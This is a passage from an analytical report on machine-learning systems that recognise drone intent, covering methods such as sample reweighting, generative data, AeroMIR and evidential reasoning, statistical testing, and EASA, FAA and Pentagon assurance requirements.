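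Even a perfect novelty detector would be a poor detector of threats. Suppose 1,000 drones pass a site. Ten are hostile, and five of those fly in familiar ways. Another 100 are harmless but fly in unfamiliar ways. The detector would correctly flag 105 flights as unfamiliar, but only five of them, about 5 per cent, would be hostile. It would also miss half of the hostile drones, and that share would grow if their operators learned to copy everyday traffic.

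The flag is still a useful reason to distrust the label. For the balloon near El Paso, "unlike anything in the training data" would have been a much better output than one of seven combat intents, though someone would still have had to identify it.

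## Which methods make intent recognition more reliable under changed conditions?

No published test shows that any method keeps intent recognition reliable on real flights that differ from the training data. Some methods help considerably in simulation. The largest measured gain comes from using features that do not depend on the layout of the guarded site, which raised accuracy at a new layout from 68.9 to 89.9 per cent. The best result on unfamiliar manoeuvres comes from AeroMIR, a fine-tuned model that combines radar, computed descriptions of the motion and a camera image. The other methods could plausibly help, but the evidence for them is much weaker.

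| Method | What it changes | Hardest published test |
|---|---|---|
| Sample reweighting | how much each training flight counts | air-combat scenario |
| Scale-invariant features | what the network receives | simulated site with a new layout |
| Generated training flights | size and balance of the training set | simulated flights from the same source |
| AeroMIR | the network and its inputs | simulated flights from unseen programs |
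| Evidential reasoning | how the system combines uncertain evidence | simulated flights with added noise |
| Trajectory-frequency Bayes | tables of likelihoods replace the network | simulated flights with three intents |
| Control-physics-informed learning | a model of the drone's motion supports the forecast | real drone flights, for forecasting only |

### Reweighting the training flights

A network can learn to rely on an irrelevant feature that accompanies an intent in the training data. To prevent this, *A Novel Air Target Intention Recognition Method Based on Sample Reweighting* gives some training flights more weight than others, so that irrelevant features no longer correlate with relevant ones. It combines these weights with a BiGRU and attention.

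Suppose closing in on a building is a real sign of attack and wind is irrelevant, but the two often occur together in a set of 100 training flights.

| | Windy | Calm |
|---|---|---|
| Closing in | 40 flights | 10 flights |
| Not closing in | 10 flights | 40 flights |

Giving each flight in the two large groups a weight of 0.625 and each flight in the two small groups a weight of 2.5 brings every group's total weight to 25. Wind then carries no information about whether a drone is closing in, so relying on it doesn't help the network predict intent. A real system has to do this for many features at once, including features with nonlinear relationships.

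The weights make the training set less informative. A standard measure of effective sample size is (Σw)²/Σw², where w is each flight's weight. Here it is 100²/156.25, so the 100 weighted flights carry about as much information as 64 unweighted ones. The weights also make a mislabelled flight in a small group count four times as much as one in a large group.

Reweighting can't make up for a combination that never occurs in the training data. If every drone that closed in had done so in strong wind, there would be no examples of closing in during calm weather to reweight. AeroIntent has this problem with probes. Its training probes all follow one program, so no choice of weights can separate what is typical of probes from what is specific to that program.

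The reweighting method outperformed some existing methods in an air-combat scenario. A program-disjoint test would measure more directly whether it helps with new tactics, but nobody has published one for this method.

### Features that do not depend on the site

For the DroneShield-AI intent network, Bayizere replaced the original 18 features, several of which depended on the site's layout, with ten scale-invariant ones.

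A *scale-invariant* feature keeps its value when all distances grow or shrink by the same factor. Suppose one drone circles a substation at 50 metres and another circles an airport terminal at 200 metres. The second drone's distance from the building is four times as large, and a network trained at the substation may never have received such a value. But distance divided by the circle's average radius is 1 in both cases.

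The new features require no extra flights and no larger network, so they are among the easiest improvements to make. But the evidence comes from a simulated test in which only the layout changed, and the same network lost far more accuracy when several conditions changed together.

Removing scale can also remove useful information. A drone circling ten metres from a bedroom window is more worrying than one circling a kilometre away, but a purely scale-invariant description could be the same for both paths. Someone has to decide which differences between sites are irrelevant, and a wrong decision removes useful evidence from the network's input.

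### Can a generator invent new tactics?

When real flights are scarce, researchers can train a second network to generate more. One common design is the *generative adversarial network*, or GAN, in which a generator G turns random numbers z into artificial flights and a discriminator D estimates the probability that a flight is real. The two train against each other on

min over G, max over D: E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

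Here x is a real flight and E means the average. The discriminator is trained to raise this value by telling real flights from generated ones, and the generator is trained to lower it by making the two indistinguishable. The ideal generator therefore reproduces the distribution of the training flights.

*IH-TCGAN*, Wang and colleagues' method, replaces the discriminator with a network that compresses real and generated flights into the same smaller space. It then penalises the distance between the two sets, including differences in the order of events. The distance is based on how far a flight in one set lies from its nearest neighbour in the other. A generated flight that resembled no existing one would therefore increase the penalty, so training discourages the kind of novelty that a defender would need.

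Such generators can still help with rare intents. In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, the test set had equal numbers of six intents, but the training set had no surveillance flights. Accuracy was 67.6 per cent, and the maximum possible was 83.3 per cent because the classifier could not identify surveillance. Accuracy was highest when added samples made surveillance about as common in the training set as each of the other intents. But the generator had been trained on existing surveillance flights, so this is evidence that it can produce more examples of a known intent, not that it can produce examples of an unknown one.

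*Diffusion models*, a newer kind of generator, learn to remove noise from examples step by step, then turn pure noise into new examples. *Air Battlefield Time Series Data Augmentation Model* (Cao, Xing and colleagues, 2025) rearranges flight data into image-like grids so that a diffusion model can process them. It also shrinks the network and speeds up generation for use on small combat platforms. The goal is again to produce synthetic data similar to the real data, so a better generator of this kind would reproduce old tactics more faithfully.

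Both kinds of generator may produce useful new mixtures, such as the altitude of one attack with the turn of another. To produce flights that differ more from the existing data, designers have to build in a criterion other than resemblance to that data. The trajectory generator in *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* searches for flights within the physical limits of each aircraft type, such as 20 to 50 metres per second for a small drone. It favours combinations of speed, climb rate and acceleration that earlier flights have not covered.

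The generator can produce movements that nobody scripted, but it doesn't show what an operator would use them for. It labels a flight an attack if the flight meets the designers' geometric definition of one, so a new tactic outside that definition would get the wrong label, even if the movement were realistic.

### How AeroMIR combines its evidence

Chen and colleagues convert all of AeroMIR's evidence into a prompt for Qwen3-VL-2B, a vision-language model with about two billion parameters. The prompt has four parts:

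- 30 radar states, each with a time, position, velocity and a rough measure of confidence
- descriptors of the motion, computed by fixed formulas
- one camera image, taken where possible from the middle of a gap in the radar track
- written definitions of the five intents, such as "tentative approach or approach-then-retreat" for a probe

The descriptors make patterns explicit that the model would otherwise have to work out from columns of numbers. For example, *radius stability* measures how closely a path resembles a circle:

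s = 1 − σ / r̄

Here r̄ is the drone's average horizontal distance from the centre of its own path, and σ is the standard deviation of that distance. The software sets negative results to 0. The descriptor is scale-invariant, so a full circle of any size gives 1, and a straight line of any length flown at constant speed gives about 0.42. Other descriptors, including radial velocity, depend on a reference point at each site. Chen and colleagues calibrated the position of that point with separate orbiting flights, and a user at a new site would have to supply it.

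The model then scores each of the five intent labels by the average log-probability of the words in that label and chooses the label with the highest score. Chen and colleagues freeze the original weights and train about 17 million additional ones on the labelled flights, so AeroMIR still needs examples of every intent.

They also trained versions with some of the evidence missing, using one of the three program-disjoint splits.

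| Evidence | Macro-F1 (%) |
|---|---|
| Image | 39.4 |
| Descriptors | 46.5 |
| Radar states | 64.9 |
| Radar states and descriptors | 65.9 |
| Radar states and image | 67.5 |
| All three | 75.7 |

Adding the descriptors to the radar states gains 1 point and adding the image gains less than 3, but adding both gains almost 11. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model benefits most from interpreting the two together. They may be right, but they tested this on a favourable split. AeroMIR averaged 69.8 over all three splits, so if the full model in this experiment is that same trained system, it averaged only about 67 on the other two. The gain from combining descriptors and image might be much smaller on those splits.

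It is also unclear what the image contributes. In AeroIntent, every flight program runs with every payload, so a drone carrying a bomb is as likely to be in transit as on a strike. Seeing the bomb therefore doesn't help identify intent, although it would at a real site. The image also shows little about the drone's movement. Su and Zhang found that the drone's apparent size changed by only 0.26 per cent on average over 16 frames, so even a short video barely shows whether it is approaching.

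Su and Zhang also tried to estimate the drone's radial velocity from image features on programs held out of training. The highest positive correlation between estimated and true values was 0.08, where 1 would be perfect. Their sample was too small to reliably detect correlations below about 0.6, so the images may contain a weaker signal. They studied their own classifiers, not AeroMIR, but their results make it more likely that the image helps AeroMIR through something other than visible motion, possibly a shortcut based on the background.

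AeroMIR's gains are uneven as well, since its recall on reconnaissance is much lower than that of the best network using only radar tracks.

### Why the untuned model scored 20 per cent

Lei and colleagues' prompting approach would need no training on labelled flights, but Chen and colleagues' version of it, which used the same Qwen model without fine-tuning, did no better than guessing. Its macro-F1 was 13.6 per cent, which suggests that it mostly used two or three of the five labels.

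The test may understate how well the untuned model can work, because Chen and colleagues told it each drone's true payload, which has no relation to intent in AeroIntent. The five intents are equally common for any given payload, so a model that inferred a strike from bombs would be right 20 per cent of the time. The untuned model could do much better on data where payload is related to intent, but nobody has tested this. For now, only the fine-tuned version has evidence of working on unfamiliar manoeuvres.

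### Rules and degrees of belief

Other methods build expert knowledge into the system instead of learning everything from examples. *An Evidential Reasoning Approach* describes a recent system of this kind, which classifies a single aircraft approaching a fighter as hostile, non-hostile or suspicious.

The system uses three rules from air-combat doctrine: the target is closing in, its nose points towards the defender, and, if it is behind the defender, the two are heading in broadly the same direction. For each second of flight, the system computes the share of time steps that satisfy each rule. A decision tree then uses these three shares and the system's estimate of the aircraft type to reach a label through a series of yes-or-no questions.

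The system calculates belief about type using *Dempster–Shafer theory*, which can assign belief to a group of possibilities without dividing it among them. Suppose a classifier that is right 80 per cent of the time gives probabilities of 50 per cent for a bomber, 40 for an airliner and 10 for a fighter. The system multiplies these by 0.8 and assigns the remaining 20 per cent to "any type". The classifier barely separates bombers from airliners, which fly alike, so the system then moves most of the belief assigned to each to the pair "bomber or airliner".

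| Possibility | Belief |
|---|---|
| Bomber | 4.4% |
| Airliner | 3.6% |
| Bomber or airliner | 64% |
| Fighter | 8% |
| Any type | 20% |

"Bomber or airliner" reflects the uncertainty better than "bomber", and a pilot can look for evidence that separates the two. In simulation, the full method misclassified 251 one-second samples of bombers, compared with 475 for a standard way of combining beliefs.

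The system also combines its estimates of intent over time. Ordinary combination can react too slowly when a target changes its behaviour, because a long attack run builds up high confidence in "hostile" that persists after the target turns away. The system therefore discards its history when new evidence conflicts with it strongly enough. This raised intent accuracy from 85 to 93 per cent, but the decision tree alone also scored 93 per cent without using any history. Compared with the tree alone, combining estimates over time raised confidence in correct answers but did not improve accuracy. An opponent might also exploit this method by turning away briefly so that the system discards the evidence from a long approach.

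The 93 per cent accuracy is weak evidence about intent because the same three rules both define which flights count as attacks and supply the decision tree's inputs. The study tested only one change in conditions, random noise added to the scaled features. Accuracy fell gradually, to 87.2 per cent at a noise standard deviation of 0.3 and 74.7 per cent at 0.7. This noise blurs known behaviour without creating new tactics, and the method does not model deception, a limitation stated in the paper.

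### Tables of likely flights

Yun and colleagues simulate many flights for each intent in advance instead of training a network. They record how often the simulated tracks pass through each part of several *phase planes*, which are graphs of one radar measurement against another, such as distance against closing speed. These frequencies form a table of likelihoods for each intent.

When a real drone appears, a naive Bayes classifier multiplies the likelihoods:

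P(intent | track) ∝ P(intent) × L₁ × L₂ × …

P(intent) is how common the intent is beforehand, and each L is the likelihood of the track in one phase plane. Suppose the likelihoods are 0.08 and 0.05 for an attack, and 0.01 and 0.02 for smuggling. Their products are 0.004 and 0.0002, so the track is 20 times as likely under attack as under smuggling. If the two intents are equally common, the probability of attack is 95 per cent. At a prison where smuggling is 50 times as common as attack, that probability falls to 29 per cent.

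An operator can make that adjustment for a new site by changing one number, without new flights or retraining. The same correction is possible with a neural network's probabilities if they are well calibrated. But the method is called "naive" because it assumes that the phase planes provide independent evidence, which is doubtful when they all describe the same track. If the second plane only repeated the first, the correct ratio would be 8 to 1, not 20 to 1.

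Yun and colleagues tested the method only in simulation. How well it worked on a different kind of attacker would depend on whether that attacker's trajectory passed through the same parts of the phase planes as the simulated attackers' trajectories.

### Adding the physics of flight

Perrusquía, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering drone intentions using control physics informed machine learning*, combine learned networks with equations for how a drone moves. They report a 48.28 per cent improvement in forecasting the drone's path. Their intent classifier doesn't use these equations. It is the Cranfield hybrid network described earlier and scores the same 97.8 per cent.

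The forecasts come from *reservoir computing*, which uses a large recurrent network with fixed random weights and trains only its output layer. The physics-informed version feeds a motion model's predictions back into the network. Perrusquía and colleagues tested it on real drone flights tracked by 25 cameras. The table shows the mean squared error of three versions.

| Steps ahead | Linear output | Linear output with physics | Support-vector output |
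|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.198 | 0.197 | 3.133 |
| 10 | 0.148 | 0.148 | 3.133 |
| 100 | 0.365 | 0.338 | 3.131 |
| 1,000 | 17.374 | 5.905 | 3.343 |
| Average | 4.521 | 1.647 | 3.185 |

The 48 per cent figure compares the averages of 1.647 and 3.185. Using physics made almost no difference to forecasts up to ten steps ahead and a small difference at 100 steps. At 1,000 steps it cut the linear version's error by two thirds, although the support-vector version had an even smaller error. Perrusquía and colleagues explain that the support-vector forecasts stay within a limited range but don't follow the drone well. The result supports using physics to keep long forecasts from diverging, but it is not evidence that physics helps a classifier identify an unfamiliar intent.

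One method infers what the drone's controller is trying to achieve. It adds up deviations from the planned path and control effort, and treats high values as a sign of anomalous behaviour. A slow spiral scored 0.40 and a fast one 313, so a fast delivery flight could look more suspicious than a slow reconnaissance flight. The method also needs the drone's tilt and thrust, which ordinary radar doesn't provide.

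### Knowledge or examples?

The strongest argument for encoding knowledge is that it requires few or no labelled flights, and researchers lack data from real hostile flights. Fraser, Perrusquía and colleagues, in *A Deep Mixture of Experts Network for Drone Trajectory Intent Classification*, point out that forecasts based on physical laws need no training data, whereas learned methods need many labelled flights. They add that physical models usually work only for short forecasts, because a drone's path over a longer period depends on what its operator wants.

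The saving in data is often smaller in practice than in theory. The evidential system learns to recognise aircraft types from 500 simulated flights of each, and Perrusquía and colleagues list the need for rich and varied data as a main limitation of their method. Yun and colleagues need no recorded attacks, but they need a simulator that reproduces how an attacker flies.

Perrusquía and colleagues object to expert-designed features because simple ones reflect their designers' biases and don't extend to complex and varied intentions. Rules also fail on tactics the experts did not foresee. For example, a hostile aircraft that directs other attackers from a distance may satisfy none of the evidential system's three rules.

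This objection is strong against relying on rules alone, but it doesn't favour a network trained in a simulator. An expert also wrote the simulated attacks, so the network has indirectly learned that expert's expectations. If the designers never imagined the tactic, neither system is prepared for it. An analyst who learns of it can add a rule the same day and check what the rule does, whereas the network needs new examples. The network is better at handling messy data, such as the noisier measurements in Bayizere's tests.

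Combining the two families therefore seems more promising than using either alone. AeroMIR partly does this, since its descriptors encode what experts consider relevant. But no published study compares the families on the same test under changed conditions. All nine systems in Chen and colleagues' comparison are neural networks, and none uses sample reweighting, evidential reasoning, trajectory-frequency Bayes or a physical model of the drone. *An Evidential Reasoning Approach* compares its system only with baselines on its own data, because earlier studies share no public benchmark.

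AeroIntent now makes a fair comparison possible. One team could build likelihood tables from the 13 training programs in each split while another trained networks on the same programs. The experts writing the rules would also have to work without seeing the five test programs, because otherwise their rules could cover tactics missing from the networks' training data.

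## How are such systems tested before lives depend on them?

A test before deployment has to show how often a classifier will miss hostile flights, and how often it will raise false alarms, at the sites where people will rely on it. Benchmark accuracy doesn't show either rate, because hostile flights are far rarer in service than in a test set, and a few hundred similar flights are weak evidence about rare errors. Civil and military authorities ask for much more than a high score. But as of late 2026, the detailed civil aviation rules for machine learning are still drafts, and none of the intent classifiers described so far comes with the evidence those drafts call for.

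### Ten hostile tracks in 10,000

Suppose a radar follows 10,000 tracks, ten of them hostile. A classifier's *sensitivity* is the share of hostile tracks it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of harmless tracks it does not flag. If both are 95 per cent, the classifier flags an average of 9.5 hostile tracks and 499.5 of the 9,990 harmless ones. Only 1.9 per cent of these 509 alarms are for hostile tracks.

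If sensitivity and specificity are both 70 per cent, there are about 3,004 alarms, of which seven (0.2 per cent) are real. The best AeroIntent systems were roughly 70 per cent accurate on unseen programs, although accuracy over five intents doesn't translate directly into sensitivity and specificity.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Hostile tracks missed |
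|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 7 | 2,997 | 0.2% | 3 |
| 95% | 95% | 9.5 | 499.5 | 1.9% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 99% | 9.9 | 99.9 | 9.0% | 0.1 |
| 70% | 99.9% | 7 | 10 | 41% | 3 |
| 95% | 99.9% | 9.5 | 10 | 49% | 0.5 |

The general relation is

real alarms / false alarms = (hostile tracks / harmless tracks) × sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

If one track in 1,000 is a threat and the classifier's sensitivity and specificity are both 95 per cent, the ratio of real to false alarms is (1/999) × (0.95/0.05), or about one real alarm for every 53 false ones. For half of the alarms to be real, the ratio of sensitivity to false-alarm rate would have to be 999 instead of 19. A classifier with 95 per cent sensitivity could then raise false alarms on at most 0.095 per cent of harmless tracks, about one in 1,050.

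Test sets hide this problem when they contain too many of the objects that the system looks for. Bayizere tested a radio-signal detector, which reports whether a drone is present but not its intent, on 1,776 recordings with a drone and 384 without. It missed 13 drones and raised 14 false alarms, so 99.2 per cent of its alarms were real. But it raised false alarms on 3.6 per cent of the recordings without a drone. At that rate, if only ten recordings in 10,000 contained a drone, it would raise about 364 false alarms, and fewer than 3 per cent of its alarms would be real.

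Such a system can still be useful as a filter. In the 95 per cent example, staff who examine only the 509 flagged tracks, instead of all 10,000, will still see nearly all of the hostile ones. Whether they can keep up depends on how fast the tracks arrive. They get about ten alarms a week if the 10,000 tracks arrive over a year, but one about every three minutes if they arrive in a day.

### What an error costs

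The harm from a false alarm depends on what people do about it. Let p be the probability that an alarm is real, L the harm that a response prevents if it is, and F the harm that the response does if it isn't. Responding is worthwhile on average if

p × L > (1 − p) × F

or, rearranged, if L/F is greater than (1 − p)/p. For the classifier with 95 per cent sensitivity and specificity, the response has to prevent at least 53 times as much harm in a real attack as it does in a false alarm. For the 70 per cent classifier, the figure is 428.

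Ordering soldiers to take cover for a few minutes does little harm, so it could easily pass the first of those thresholds at a base like Tower 22. Shooting down an aircraft with people aboard might kill as many people as the attack would have. L and F are then about equal, so p has to be above 50 per cent. The same classifier can be accurate enough to justify sounding a siren but far too inaccurate to justify firing. Readers can't judge whether its error rates are acceptable unless the test report names the intended response.

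With five intents there are 20 ways to mistake one for another, and each can do a different amount of harm. The calculation also gives every false alarm the same weight, but the hundredth probably does more harm than the first if staff begin to ignore alarms.

EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, says that an AI tool used by aviation organisations may need no formal approval if people fully and independently verify its outputs. If people rely on the outputs without such checks in work that affects safety, the approval process should be more thorough when the risk is higher. An intent label would usually belong in this stricter category, because a guard with 50 seconds to act has no independent way to verify what a drone's operator intends.

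### Three thousand flights without an error

Rare errors take many flights to measure. Suppose that a classifier raises a false alarm on a share q of harmless flights, and that testers try it on n independent ones. The probability that they see no false alarm is (1 − q)ⁿ. If that probability is below 5 per cent for some value of q, a perfect result is reasonable evidence that the true rate is lower. The borderline value satisfies

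(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When q is small, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so

q ≈ 3/n

By what statisticians call the *rule of three*, testers need about 3,000 harmless flights without a false alarm to show with 95 per cent confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1 per cent. At about that rate, half of the alarms in the earlier example would be real. If one false alarm occurs, the testers need about 4,700 flights in total, with no other false alarms.

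The same rule applies to missed attacks. Sixty attacks without a miss show only that the classifier misses fewer than 5 per cent. Cosuti's system recognised all ten of the Dutch Army's mock attacks, but a system that missed 26 per cent of such attacks would still get ten out of ten about one time in 20. (The approximation 3/n gives 30 per cent here because it is less accurate for small samples.)

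Harmless flights are much easier to collect than hostile ones. A busy airport or power station could run the classifier on 3,000 passing flights without acting on its labels, though staff would still have to confirm that the flights were harmless, for instance from flight plans. A site with ten hostile flights a year would need six years to collect 60, so testers have to stage them. If the classifier makes no errors on the staged attacks, the rule of three bounds its error rate only for attacks like those, and real attacks may differ.

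### Forty-five versions of one flight

The rule of three also assumes that the flights are independent, which test flights often aren't. If a classifier mislabels one spiral approach, it will probably mislabel the same approach flown with a different payload, so the second flight adds little evidence.

A standard formula measures the loss. Suppose that a test has k flight programs with m flights each, so that n = km. Let σ² be the variance of one flight's result, counted as 1 if the label is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let ρ be the correlation between the results of two flights from the same program. The number of correct labels within one program has the variance

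mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The accuracy over all n flights therefore has a variance of σ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ]/n. With independent flights it would be σ²/n, so the n flights are worth only

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. This is the *effective sample size*.

Chen and colleagues report that each AeroIntent test has 225 flights, in five groups of 45, with each group coming from a single program. If the correlation ρ between results within a group is 0.5, the effective sample size is 225/(1 + 44 × 0.5), or about 10. It is about 42 if ρ is 0.1, and five if every flight in a group gives the same result. With an effective sample size of 10, an accuracy of 72 per cent has a standard error of about 14 percentage points, compared with 3 points for 225 independent flights.

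Chen and colleagues do not report ρ, but 0.5 is plausible. Su and Zhang's classifier based on the box around the drone performed unevenly enough across unseen programs to imply that ρ was at least about 0.35. Repeating the AeroIntent test with three selections of programs gives more evidence than a single test, but less than three times as much, because the benchmark has only two escape programs and at least one of them must appear in more than one test.

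Simulating more versions of the same programs would hardly help. As m grows, the effective sample size approaches k/ρ, so if ρ is 0.5, five programs can never provide more information than ten independent flights. Matching 3,000 independent flights would take at least 1,500 programs. These figures are rough because the formula describes the variance of an average, not the chance of a perfect run. Real flights can form groups too. Three thousand passes by one delivery company's drones on the same two routes contain much less information than 3,000 flights by different operators.

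### Where the system is meant to work

Test flights have to come from the conditions in which people will use the classifier. The *operational design domain* (ODD) is the written set of conditions in which a system is meant and approved to work. For an intent classifier, it might specify one model of radar, drones of 1 to 25 kilograms flying below 150 metres, winds up to 12 metres per second, and gaps in the track of no more than three seconds.

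In guidance published in 2024, EASA separates the operating conditions of the whole system from the more detailed operational design domain (ODD) of its machine-learning component. For example, an airport might approve a system for "small drones within five kilometres, day and night", but the engineers would also need the ranges and combinations of speed, altitude, update rate and noise that the network can handle. They use this ODD to select and prepare training data, and later to monitor inputs in service. EASA treats a correct and complete ODD as a precondition for good data sets.

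The place where a system is used may differ from its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions it was designed for. HORIBA MIRA's *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance Framework* (2023), a British proposal for self-driving vehicles, adds a *target operating domain*, a description of the actual place of deployment. The University of Warwick gives the example of a vehicle that isn't designed for snow but will operate in London, where it sometimes snows. Warwick's assessment method checks whether the training and test scenarios include snow anyway. A drone classifier that wasn't designed to handle birds needs the same check if it will be used on a coast, where birds are common.

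The road industry also has a standard, ISO 21448, for failures that occur when nothing is broken. It classifies driving scenarios as known or unknown, and as safe or hazardous. Developers try to make the known hazardous scenarios safe and to discover the unknown hazardous ones through testing. An unfamiliar flight poses the same kind of problem, because the radar and computer can work perfectly while the network gives the wrong label. But the Dutch research organisation TNO (2025) considers ISO 21448 and a related American standard, UL 4600, insufficient for AI that learns from data, and points out that an operational design domain (ODD) is hard to specify mathematically.

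Software can check whether the wind or altitude is within an ODD's limits, and sound a warning if it isn't. But in an ODD for hostile flights, no sensor can check a condition such as "attackers use only the tactics in the training data". If the ODD includes that condition, the system can leave its approved domain without anybody knowing, and an opponent has a reason to make it do so. If the ODD omits it, the developer has to show that the classifier works on unknown tactics, which no finite set of test flights can fully show.

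### Civil rules are still in draft

EASA's 2024 guidance lists drone detection at and around airports among its applications, so it could plausibly cover an airport's intent classifier too. The guidance sets out objectives for developers but, in EASA's words, is not yet "definitive or detailed guidance". The agency published its first proposed rules for trustworthy AI in November 2025. Public comment closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not yet answered the comments, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to specific fields of aviation. In June 2026, EASA released a draft third edition of the guidance, which extends it to more autonomous systems.

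New methods are needed partly because ordinary software tests reveal little about a neural network. Engineers usually measure how much of a program's code their tests have run. But Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who all work for aerospace companies, point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test can achieve 100 per cent coverage of a neural network, because nearly every part of it helps process every input. A classifier could therefore reach full coverage with data from one flight and still mislabel the next flight.

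EASA's alternative is *learning assurance*, a planned set of checks on the data, the training and the finished network. Developers have to document where the data came from, verify the labels, look for gaps in the ODD, and test the network on noisy and abnormal inputs as well as independent data that reflects real operations. For an intent classifier, verifying the labels may be the hardest part.

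One objective is for developers to provide *quantifiable generalisation bounds*, meaning numerical limits on how much worse the network could do on new data. The classical bounds described earlier are too loose for this. Bezzecchi and colleagues say that developers typically combine extensive tests on difficult data with theoretical analysis. EASA has sponsored research into practical methods, but according to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), regulators still offer no guidance on which tools and methods to use for the ODD-related objectives.

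EASA also limits how much can depend on machine learning. Aviation engineers assign equipment a design assurance level based on the worst effect of its failure, from A (catastrophic) to D (minor). Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first exclude machine-learning components from levels A and B. The 2024 guidance covers only networks that stop learning before approval.

### The missing standard

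Regulators and manufacturers hope to rely on a joint standard from SAE International, which calls it ARP6983, and its European counterpart EUROCAE, which calls it ED-324. It would cover the development of a machine-learning component, from requirements and data to the version that runs on the aircraft or ground system. The first edition would apply only to levels C and D because the committee has not agreed on guidance for A and B.

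In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming to publish the standard in June 2026, but in late October 2026 EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. Supporting documents, including one on use cases, have a target date of June 2027. A manufacturer can prepare for the standard now but can't yet claim to comply with it.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is worried that the draft focuses too much on the development process and too little on the finished network. A team could follow every step correctly and still produce a poor classifier. The FAA has described six characteristics that it expects developers to turn into requirements for each system: the network's precision, its behaviour, its expected error, the statistical confidence in its output, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and the completeness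 of its data. "Behaviour" includes what the network does with inputs outside its ODD, which the FAA calls unintended behaviour. For a closed-set intent classifier, that would include assigning a combat intent to a party balloon.

### Approval one case at a time

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in 2024, relies on existing approval procedures wherever possible and starts with uses where an error does little harm. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe an early example, a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to pilots. The company described the network's ODD, training data and test results, and the FAA agreed on what evidence would show compliance. The function is at level D, and a pilot decides whether to follow each recommendation.

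This approach produces evidence about real products sooner than waiting for a complete rulebook. But a cruising-altitude network is a very favourable case. Collins used it to replace a slower conventional calculation, which engineers can run to get the right answer for as many test inputs as they like. An intent classifier has no reference calculation to check against, and its wrong labels could do far more harm than a less efficient altitude.

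A recent dispute over another FAA tool shows why testers should set pass marks before they begin. SMART is an AI system that predicts congestion and suggests flight routes. According to a letter from 24 members of Congress, reported in MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation*, the FAA started using SMART around Washington in September 2026 and planned to validate it for 90 days, but expanded it nationwide after 50. On 1 December a congressman asked the FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, which benchmarks would show that the tool was ready to expand, and Bedford named none. He did say that a safety officer was part of the project and that SMART is separate from the systems that keep aircraft apart. The tool may well be safe, but without a benchmark set in advance, outsiders can't tell whether it passed.

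### What armed forces require

Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon reissued in January 2023, is the main US text on autonomy in weapons. It covers autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further human action, and semi-autonomous weapons, for which a person selects the targets. A semi-autonomous weapon can include software that identifies potential targets or draws an operator's attention to them. The directive would therefore apply to an intent classifier built into a counter-drone gun, but probably not to one that only alerts a guard.

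The directive requires realistic testing and asks for confidence that weapons will work "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". This requirement is central to intent recognition, and civil guidance has no close equivalent. To meet it, a tester could let experienced drone pilots study the classifier's responses and then try to deceive it. A fixed set of recorded flights can't meet it, because the recorded pilots can't adapt to the classifier's responses.

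The directive uses related terms, such as the intended operational environment, mission and targets, instead of an ODD. It also requires consistency with the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which say that AI systems must have explicit, well-defined uses and be tested within those uses throughout their lives. The principles also call for auditable data sources, but this is a weaker requirement than showing that the data represent the conditions of use.

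The directive sets no maximum error rate. It requires the standard of testing to match the potential consequences of an unintended engagement or a loss of control, which is sensible but leaves the officials who approve each weapon to decide what error rate is acceptable. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. Weapons that defend a staffed base against sudden or massed attacks under an operator's supervision are exempt from that review but not from testing. Many automated counter-drone defences could qualify for this exemption.

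A Pentagon manual from December 2024, DoDM 5000.101, covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, in which typical users try a system in realistic conditions. A Pentagon guidebook from February 2025 covers developmental testing, which engineers do while still designing the system. An intent classifier needs both, because developmental tests can use thousands of simulated flights to find weaknesses, and operational tests can reveal whether a crew gets the label in time to use it.

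The British counterpart is Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which covers more than weapons. The Ministry of Defence published the first part in November 2024. The publication puts into practice the ministry's 2022 ethical principles, one of which requires AI systems to be reliable, robust and secure. Systems must perform within acceptable limits, and the ministry must review and test those limits regularly, particularly when a system learns or moves to a new context. Another principle requires the people responsible to reduce the risk of unintended bias and harm, including after a change or redeployment. A British base that moved a classifier from desert to coast would therefore have reason to retest it, even if the software stayed the same. As in the United States, the principles let each project set its own acceptable error rate.

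### Monitoring and retesting

An approval is based on a system at one moment, but radars, traffic and opponents change. EASA therefore suggests that authorities ask how an operator will detect declining performance and changes in the data after deployment. According to Unmanned Airspace, the FAA's roadmap treats in-service data as a way to find deficiencies quickly and decide how urgently to correct them.

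Monitoring works well when the right answer soon becomes known. An airline can check within hours whether a predicted arrival time was correct. A base often can't check an intent label, but it can still monitor how often the classifier raises alarms, its confidence scores, and whether the tracks resemble the training data. These measurements can reveal a new radar fault or a change in traffic, but not concept shift.

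The authorities agree that changes to a system need new evidence. Under EASA's guidance, a change to the computer or software that runs a network requires an analysis of which objectives the developer must meet again. Directive 3000.09 requires regression tests after changes to a weapon's software, to check that critical safety features still work. It may also require a new senior review if the algorithms, mission, environment, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially. An opponent who adopts new countermeasures can therefore make a review necessary even if the defender hasn't changed the software.

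An update to the radar's tracking software can affect an intent classifier as much as retraining the network. If the new tracker smooths positions more heavily, it may remove the small turns that the classifier uses to recognise a search pattern. A check limited to the classifier's code and weights would find no change.

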